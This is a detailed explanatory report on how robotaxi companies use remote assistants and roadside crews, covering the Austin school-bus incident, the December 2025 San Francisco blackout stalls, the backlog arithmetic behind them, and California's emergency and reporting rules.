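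| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centers | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Markey's office considers these differences a safety risk because a dangerous situation can arise within tenths of a second. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance.

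Waymo answers that its workers aren't there to prevent collisions, which is the software's job. This is convincing, since no worker could read and answer a question within tenths of a second, even with no network delay. The difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds therefore matters little for a company that only gives advice. How often a car waits for minutes matters more, but none of the letters includes that information.

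### Advice or remote driving

Network delay matters much more when a person steers the car remotely. The remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and a command to brake takes just as long to reach the car. The table shows how far a car travels during these delays, using Waymo's as an example. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances.

| Speed | 150 ms each way | 250 ms each way |
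|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |

A longer delay than usual would add to these distances. A lost connection would leave a remotely driven car without a driver, whereas with remote assistance the automated driving system is still driving.

Remote driving also takes more staff, because someone steering one car can't help another. Security is another argument against it. Aurora built its trucks without remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so neither its own staff nor an intruder can drive one from a distance.

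But advice works only if the software can find an acceptable way to follow it, and the check that protects a car from bad advice can also make it refuse good advice. One simulated car stood for half an hour in front of two cardboard boxes because its planner left too much room around them. If the planner applied the same margin to a worker's suggestion, it would reject the suggestion too. A remote driver could have steered the car between the boxes in a few seconds.

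Tesla allows remote driving for cases like this. According to Tesla's letter, workers may take direct control as a last resort, so that a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to come and move it. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. (Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that the car has to be stationary.) The automated driving system has to grant access, and the connection and the car's own systems have to be working properly. Remote driving therefore wouldn't help with a car whose main computer had failed.

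Waymo rejects remote driving but has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained worker in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering held at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo can argue that this isn't remote driving because the worker doesn't steer continuously, but the worker, not the planner, decides that the car should move. At 2 miles an hour, the car takes about 11 seconds to travel 10 meters, which is a long time in a freeway lane but much shorter than the wait for a tow truck.

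### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the best-documented case of wrong remote advice, which happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on a street with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

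Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker a confirmation check: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the Waymo on its right. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer, and its account doesn't describe what was on the worker's screen. Network delay is an unlikely explanation, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the Waymo passed, so a slightly old picture would have shown them too. The worker may have overlooked the arms, or may have seen an image taken when the flashing lights were dark. The other cars driving past may have made it look as if the bus had no active signals.

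All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. Whether that doubt is justified depends on the kind of advice. If a worker suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect and reject the path if a cyclist is in the way. But a car sends a confirmation check when its software is uncertain about something, so the software has much less to compare the answer with. In Austin, the way past the bus was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

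The software can still take its own evidence into account. Let p be the probability it gave to active signals before asking, and let e be the share of such questions that workers answer wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

Suppose that workers are wrong 1 percent of the time. If p, the probability that the signals are active, was 50 percent before the car asked, a "No" lowers it to 1 percent. If p was 95 percent, a "No" lowers it only to 16 percent, which is far too high for driving past a bus that may be loading children. The car should then ask someone else. A second "No" would lower p to about 0.2 percent, if the two workers' mistakes are independent, and would take only a few more seconds. The NTSB doesn't report what probability the Waymo's software had assigned before it asked.

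Operators could also require two "No" answers before the car drives on, but let a single "Yes" keep it waiting. A mistaken "Yes" keeps the car behind its stop line a little longer, while a mistaken "No" sends it past children.

The Austin case therefore disproves the broad claim that software rejects unsafe advice, but not the narrower claim that it won't drive into something its sensors can detect. A single case can't show how often workers are wrong. Motional wrote that remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated this information as confidential, Tesla didn't answer the question, and Aurora replied only that its workers don't operate the trucks. Zoox referred Markey to its public crash reports, but such reports would not include a case like Austin, because nothing was hit. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, but wrong advice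 on an ordinary street might never be discovered.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers and had not hit anything in these incidents, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Human drivers break this law too, including five at this stop, but the Waymo car had stopped for the bus and then received a wrong answer from a remote worker. The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and the agency can only make recommendations. NHTSA, which can act against Waymo directly, opened a query into 2,895 of the company's cars over school bus violations in November 2026, after a recall, as Claims Journal reports in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

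### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

Markey's main complaint is that no company would disclose how often its cars need help. His office argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without that figure. Waymo replied that the figure is a trade secret. It added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most of them on their own, and that requests per mile have fallen considerably. May Mobility objected that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead people.

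Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by early 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at going around such obstacles. They may still need as much help overall, though, because the share would also fall if other kinds of requests increased.

Waymo's staffing figures put a limit on how much help its cars can be getting. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reports about 70 workers on duty at any time, 3,000 cars and over 4 million miles a week. Even if all the workers were busy around the clock, this would leave:

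70 workers × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 miles ≈ 11 seconds of help per mile

At an average of 20 miles an hour, a mile takes 180 seconds, so a worker could be involved for at most about 6 percent of the driving time. The true share must be lower, since workers also take breaks and wait for requests. It is therefore very unlikely that people are secretly driving the cars. But time is a poor measure of how important the help is, since the Austin worker sent a car past a school bus with one word.

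Waymo is also the only one of the seven companies with remote workers abroad. Peña told Markey this at a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the 70 are in two cities in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driver's licenses, which Markey's office says don't prove that they know American traffic rules. Waymo replied that it trains them in local rules and tests them separately for each type of request. Only its US workers deal with collisions, the police and other complicated events.

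A driver's license matters little for checking whether a car is clean, but it may matter for answering a question about a road closure. The worker in the Austin case was in Michigan, though. Markey's office asks whether this worker had a US license and whether a slow connection contributed to the mistake, but a badly designed screen or a moment of inattention could cause the same mistake in any country.

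Markey's office also raised a security concern when it announced the inquiry, warning that hostile actors could take over an overseas center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo encrypts the connection, limits what each worker's account can do, and says no worker can drive a car. An intruder would therefore have much less power than Markey fears. But one who could answer confirmation checks might deliberately repeat the Austin error with many cars, so the car's ability to double-check an answer matters for security too.

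Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides what is safe. No common rule limits working hours, for example. Aurora's workers have 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies have programs to manage fatigue.

The companies reply that standards exist. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published recommendations for remote assistance in 2023, and Aurora and Waymo say they follow them. Waymo also had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its program in 2025. Zoox must meet training and reporting conditions under its exemption from NHTSA. These are real safeguards, but the industry's recommendations are voluntary, and NHTSA's conditions apply only to Zoox.

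### Legislation since the inquiry

Markey asked NHTSA in March 2026 to investigate remote assistance, and his office announced a bill covering remote workers' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. Other lawmakers have since addressed parts of the problem.

A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require all remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* reports that the bill left committee with support from both parties. Aurora's workers are already in the country, and the provision wouldn't affect Waymo's robotaxis.

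California went further, though not as far as it first planned. An early version of Senate Bill 1246 would have required both remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States and hold California licenses, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also called for at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to a California Legislature analysis. Waymo had about one worker on duty for every 43 cars across its whole fleet in February 2026. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill placed the same requirements on both roles although the work is very different.

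The governor signed a milder version on September 30, 2026, effective July 1, 2028. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no fixed ratio. Only remote drivers have to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California, so Waymo's workers in the Philippines can continue to give advice. The law's introduction still includes the argument for the stricter rule, that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the country to keep delays short, but the binding sections don't apply that requirement to remote assistants.

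The staffing provision is the most likely to shorten stops. Companies must have enough workers to respond "immediately" whenever a car or caller needs support, unless a wider failure of the phone network prevents it. They must also have enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they expect. The law doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, but since July 2026 California has given operators 30 seconds to answer emergency calls from police and firefighters, as The Legal 500 explains in *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

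None of these measures would reveal how often cars need help. The *AV Safety Data Act*, which Senator Edward J. Markey introduced in January 2026, shortly before he wrote to the companies, would do so in part. It would require companies to report every time a car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue without a remote operator or someone on the scene. They would not have to report questions that workers answer while the car is still moving.

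## Clearing stopped cars, one at a time or by the hundred

When remote advice doesn't get a stopped car moving, somebody has to go to it. Waymo (2024) says its roadside assistance team retrieves the car by hand. On its help page, Waymo promises that a team member in a yellow vest will reach a stranded passenger "within a few minutes" and drive the car to its destination. In practice, tow-truck drivers, passersby, police officers and firefighters also do some of this work.

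### Recovering one car

The easiest fix is closing a door. A Waymo can't set off with a door open, so when a passenger leaves one ajar, the car plays a message asking anyone nearby to close it. If nobody does, a tow-truck driver can earn more than $20 through an app called Honk for closing it, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*.

The same app offers $60 to $80 for towing a Waymo, which tow companies find less attractive. The cars have all-wheel drive, so they need a flatbed truck, which normally costs a lot more. Waymo also doesn't share a stuck car's exact location, even though the car has to track its position precisely to drive. One tow operator told the Washington Post that finding the car can take from 10 minutes to an hour.

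Police and firefighters often reach a stopped car before anyone from the company. San Francisco's firefighters start with hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes this procedure. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports at least six emergencies in which responders had to drive a Waymo out of the way.

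Shortly before 5 p.m. on August 30, 2025, a burning car set fire to the vegetation beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the flames jumped across the freeway. The California Highway Patrol closed both directions and escorted stranded drivers back the wrong way to an exit, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). A Waymo with a passenger was among the stranded cars. Its software couldn't make the maneuver, which is understandable because it should almost never drive the wrong way on a freeway.

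Waymo's remote staff couldn't get the car out either, so one of them called 911. According to TechCrunch, the employee asked for officers to drive the car away and find the passenger another ride. An officer spent about 30 minutes taking the car to a park-and-ride lot, according to The Machine Herald's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's story. Most drivers of the other cars needed only an escort.

### The shooting in Austin

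The recovery in Austin on March 1, 2026, was much faster. The first 911 call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped across Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, according to The Austin Chronicle. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and was trying to make a U-turn.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the rest from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had taken another route, and officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the car had not significantly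 hindered the response.

Most coverage is about this one car, but a second blockage minutes later was probably worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos stopped in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle. The city's statement that patient care did not suffer refers to the first blockage, on Nueces Street.

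Austin expects operators to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. An operator can do this with a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that its cars may not cross. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told a city hearing in April that the zone Waymo set up that night was significantly smaller.

Getting a car to move does not always get it out of the way. In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. When the hose filled with pressurized water, the car got stuck on top of it.

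Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders around the world to handle its cars. The officer on Nueces Street followed that training, which clearly saved time. But the training also makes public employees part of a private company's recovery plan. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, argues that responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing automated vehicles. Two minutes of one officer's time is a small subsidy, but the arrangement depends on very few cars needing help at once.

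### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's customers there. Traffic signals went dark across the city.

A Waymo treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns in the order they arrive, but sometimes it first sends a confirmation check to a remote worker and stays where it is until the worker answers. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed at about noon that day and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation checks rose far above normal. Workers fell behind, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

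City records show an earlier problem at the substation fire that caused the blackout. Firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move the car before more units could get in. A single car doesn't disprove Waymo's account, and it may have stopped for some other reason.

At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to a spot near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance got there 40 minutes late.

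Meanwhile, a building was burning near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. At 5:32 and again at 5:37, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. But a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up a fire crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was at the emergency management department, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story.

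Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA's filing, though some reports describe all 53 minutes as hold time. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day.

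Waymo had been warned by an earlier emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help. The mayor had to text the company then too.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. Mawakana wrote to Lurie at 8:24 p.m. that all the reported locations were clear, and that crews had cleared them before 7. But the city received more reports between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day. Some of these may have been late reports of earlier stops. Others were probably about cars returning to a depot, which had to cross the same dark intersections. Some of Waymo's facilities had lost power too.

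### Counting cars and stoppages

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. By the commission's definition, each was a stop of at least two minutes during which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The number has since turned into a number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later hearing, and Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 became inoperable. In fact, only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours:

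1,593 stoppages ÷ 829 cars ≈ 1.9 stoppages per car

Some cars must have stopped several times, and others may not have stopped at all. "Inoperable" is also wrong for most of the stopped cars, since more than 96 percent of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest ended when somebody retrieved the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage, though a few of those cars were parked out of the way.

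Waymo points out that its count includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. But the count leaves out any stop shorter than two minutes, even in the middle of an intersection.

In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published soon after the blackout, the company emphasizes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at one of them, at most about 23 percent of the crossings would have involved a long wait:

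1,593 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 23%

The true share is lower, so the cars handled most dark signals without a long stop. But a car that crosses nine intersections and then blocks the tenth for five minutes will still hold up many people.

The city identified 42 separate reports about robotaxis at specific locations between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven concerned Waymos blocking Muni vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers its figures far too low because employees had more urgent work than filing reports. Its records show that responders moved a Waymo at least four times, while Waymo knew of only two.

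The retrievals were few compared with the stoppages, but they take much longer. As an invented example, suppose that ten crews each need 45 minutes to reach a car and take it away:

64 cars ÷ 10 crews × 45 minutes ≈ 5 hours

Tow companies also got many requests that evening, according to Jalopnik. They had little reason to put Waymo's offers first when other drivers needed tows too.

### The hearing of March 2026

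A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on March 2, 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response program, accepted full responsibility for the "communication gaps". According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, he also conceded that Waymo "did not perform well".

Cooper said Waymo didn't stop all trips immediately because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. A colleague, Chinmay Jain, said the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These reasons make sense for a short outage, but they don't explain why dispatchers couldn't get through on the phone.

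Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, complained that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company agreed that it relied too much on first responders, but it declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. In February, it had already published part of the answer about remote workers.

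### How a backlog grows

Waymo's explanation, that too many cars asked for help at once, is easy to check with simple arithmetic. Waymo reported about 70 workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. The other figures here are invented. Each request takes a worker one minute, and any worker can answer any request. The fleet normally sends 40 requests a minute, or one per car every 75 minutes. Then 800 of the cars enter a blackout, and each sends three extra requests an hour:

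extra requests = 800 × 3 ÷ 60 = 40 a minute

The workers can answer 70 requests a minute, but 80 now arrive, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting. The next car to ask has to wait this long before anyone picks up its request:

300 ÷ 70 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Well before that, after seven minutes, a new request takes two minutes, one in the queue and one with a worker, which is long enough to count as a stoppage. The backlog would eventually stop growing, but only because so many cars would be standing still, unable to reach the next dark signal and ask again.

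In normal times, 70 workers would seem like plenty, since they would be busy only 57 percent of the time. If the cars' requests were independent, more than 70 would arrive in a single minute only about three times a year, and the workers would catch up almost at once. Independent requests even out across a large fleet because most cars are driving normally while one needs help with a road closure. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time.

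A six-hour blackout would add 14,400 requests to the 403,200 that the fleet sends in a normal week, an increase of less than 4 percent. A company that hired staff in proportion to that increase would add three people, but it would need ten just to keep the backlog from growing.

Fleet growth makes this worse if the cars also get better at everyday driving. If the fleet doubles and each car asks for help half as often, the normal workload stays the same, so the company has no obvious reason to hire more people. But 1,600 cars may now be in the blackout, and unless they have also improved at dark signals, they will send 80 extra requests a minute instead of 40.

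If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance may have to wait behind 300 others, some of them on empty side streets. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

Koopman judged from the early reports that the software had not failed. In Fortune, he called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. This is mostly right, but the line between software and operational failure is blurry here, because the company had chosen the software's settings for requesting help when its fleet was much smaller.

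### Other mass stalls

Robotaxis have stopped in groups for several other reasons, and what it takes to clear them depends on the cause.

| Event | Cars involved | Shared cause | What it took to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, August 2023 | About 10 in North Beach | Poor wireless connection or pedestrians, according to different statements | Not reported for North Beach |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stoppages | Dark signals and slow answers | Mostly an answer from a remote worker |
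| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 | "System failure" | Police and company staff |
| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | About 12 | Gridlock, then empty batteries | Roadside crews and tow trucks |

The Cruise cars jammed two narrow streets in North Beach on a Friday night, a day after the state let the company expand. Cruise first blamed a music festival for overloading the wireless network and delaying its connection to the cars. The festival was about four miles away, as NBC Bay Area notes. Five days after the jam, Cruise said instead that pedestrians had deliberately interfered with the cars, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). People standing around a car would stop it, but it is hard to be confident in either explanation because Cruise changed its account.

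Several other Cruise cars stalled near the festival itself that weekend. A police officer drove one away but couldn't get control of the rest, and the street had to close, according to Fortune (2023).

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, and sent officers along with company staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some of the cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers couldn't simply walk to a sidewalk. One passenger, Lu, spent nearly two hours in the middle of the Third Ring Road with trucks passing on both sides. His video shows the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

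Nobody reported injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind. China then paused authorizations for new licenses, test projects and expansion, including for Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

In both Wuhan and San Francisco, people couldn't reach the company when they most needed to. The same event that stops the cars also overloads a phone line staffed for a normal evening. If the cars and the phone line also depend on the same computers or network, one fault can disable both.

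On July 4, 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymos after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran down, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo and San Francisco's fire department needed several hours to reach and clear the cars.

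A car with an empty battery can't follow a remote worker's advice, and a police officer can't drive it away. A robotaxi keeps using power while it stands still, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning are running. If they draw 3 kilowatts (an invented figure), a car with 10 kilowatt-hours left will last a little over three hours, and one with 60 will last 20 hours. An operator could therefore avoid most of this problem by charging its cars before a big event.

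A worse blackout would combine these problems. According to the Stanford commentary, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance if the outage had taken down all wireless networks. Many of the stoppages that ended when a remote worker answered would then have lasted until someone reached the car. If half of the 829 cars had needed one of the ten imaginary crews, at 45 minutes each, the last car would have waited about 31 hours. An earthquake, which Koopman gives as an example, could also block the roads those crews would use.

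### Fewer questions, more staff or an earlier halt

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce how often its cars request remote help. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark traffic signals. Jain told the supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

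In the queue example, reducing the extra requests from three an hour to one would lower the total to about 53 a minute, and there would be no backlog. The company can also do this quickly, because it can send the instruction to every car at once.

But Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to proceed without them. Whether the checks are worth the delay depends on how often the workers correct the cars. If workers agree with the car practically every time, the checks add little except delay, but if they stop one car in a hundred from driving into cross-traffic, the checks would have prevented dozens of dangerous crossings that day. Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include this figure.

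The new instruction also has to allow for police directing traffic by hand, as they did at some intersections during the blackout. There, cars have to follow the officer instead of treating the dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars have had trouble with officers' signals, including in the collision of May 2026. It would be safer to drop the check only where the car can see that nobody is directing traffic.

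Extra staff would help with every kind of question, including ones the company hasn't thought of, but they have to start within minutes. If the first of them log on after half an hour, 300 cars are already waiting, and even 20 extra workers would need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog while requests keep coming. Operators would therefore need trained people who normally do other work in the same building or can log on from home. The supervisors also discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a food delivery service, to help stalled cars on the street.

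Suspending the service early is the surest way to keep the problem from growing. Koopman thinks Waymo should have done this as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The main argument against it is that people need rides in a blackout. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that he ordered an Uber to the airport because his train station was closed, and his driver had to swerve through five Waymos at an intersection. The human driver was more useful to him than a robotaxi waiting for advice, though a robotaxi that kept moving would have been useful too.

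A company could limit service without shutting it down entirely. It could stop accepting new trips in the affected area, let the current ones finish, and park each empty car at the nearest suitable curb instead of sending it across town. Mawakana also wrote to the mayor that pulling over could be better than driving back through the congestion. Waymo does seem to have become quicker to pause service. Days after the blackout, it paused rides in the Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to Particle News' *Waymo blackout stalls prompt probes, software fixes and a second Bay Area*.

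### California's rules for emergencies

California had already passed a law on some of these failures, but it was not yet in force at the time of the blackout. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1777 on September 27, 2024, according to the office of its author, Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024). Its emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026.

The text on FindLaw requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever one of their cars is on a public road. The person who answers must know the status of all the company's cars and be able to immobilize a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car must have a voice link that gives nearby officials the same access within 30 seconds. If a car has controls that let someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the controls and training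 in how to use them.

Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area by sending an *emergency geofencing message*. The company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet.

Under these rules, Waymo would have had to send its fleet away from the Chinatown fire by 5:34 p.m., two minutes before the first fire crew arrived. The dispatcher who called at 5:43 would have reached someone before 5:44. These steps might have kept the car off Grant Avenue, or at least let the firefighters move it sooner.

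However, the deadlines apply to answering the phone and sending the order, and the law sets none for moving the car. A car waiting at a dark signal for a remote worker may receive an order to leave but be unable to follow it. California's DMV confirmed this reading when it wrote its detailed rules. After companies objected that a draft went further than the law, the department changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the duty to issue directions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

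The DMV can still act if cars stay in the zone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that violations may lead to a restricted or suspended permit. The same rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, which would reduce the number of cars that can stall at once.

In its filing, San Francisco asks the state to make operators write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Exercises would be particularly useful for testing the hotline, because a company can answer one test call within 30 seconds and still fail when 31 real calls come in on the same evening.

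The law also doesn't relieve the city's firefighters of the work Carroll complained about. It gives them quicker access to a car's controls, so they may end up moving more cars than before. An officer can drive a Waymo that has a steering wheel into a garage, as one did in Austin, but can't do the same with newer vehicles such as the Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab, which have no steering wheel.

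## Measuring how well a fleet handles the unexpected

Anyone can time whether a robotaxi company answers the phone within 30 seconds, but it is much harder to tell whether its cars are getting better at handling the unexpected, because the companies hold most of the evidence and prefer to publish crash figures.

### What to ask for

City officials and regulators judging a fleet should ask how often its cars get stuck per mile, where and for how long they are stuck, and how long the company takes to clear them. They should also ask how often the cars request help, and how often the cars keep driving when they should have stopped.

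Any one of these figures can be misleading by itself. Suppose one fleet has 100 stoppages per million miles, each lasting a minute on a side street, and another has 10, each lasting ten minutes on streetcar tracks. Both block a street for 100 minutes per million miles, but the second causes far more trouble. A company could also reduce its stoppages by making its cars less cautious, and the added risk would show up only in a count of the times they drove on when they should have stopped.

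California collects most of this information. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) set the main rules, after a dispute over which events companies should report. The commission's staff wanted a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only cars that somebody had to retrieve, because cars are required to be able to reach that condition and doing so doesn't always mean something went wrong. San Francisco thought it could be helpful to report every call for remote assistance.

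The commission settled on the "stoppage event", the measure behind Waymo's count for the blackout. A stop that needs outside help counts toward the fleet-wide totals after 30 seconds and requires its own report after two minutes. The clock starts when the car stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then another 40 seconds for help has therefore had a stoppage of 130 seconds.

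For each stoppage of two minutes or more, the company has to report the coordinates and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk, a transit vehicle or a fire station. If staff went to the car, the report also includes when they set off and arrived. The commission should therefore have nearly all the information an official would want about stoppages during passenger service.

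The public sees much less of this data. At a conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later published the count of 1,593 stoppages, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports (Waymo, 2026). SFMTA complained in February that this kept the city from seeing how long the stoppages lasted or where they happened. The city's own records contained 42 incidents from the evening of the blackout, so a city that relies on phone calls and staff reports may miss most stoppages.

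Waymo also argues that an expert has to review each event by hand to evaluate it. Raw counts can mislead without that review, since a worker may have answered a question just as the car was about to move anyway. But reporting times and places takes no expert judgment, so the need for review is a weak reason to withhold them.

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject such confidentiality claims. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers other matters, such as airports and permit exemptions, and leaves the proceeding open.

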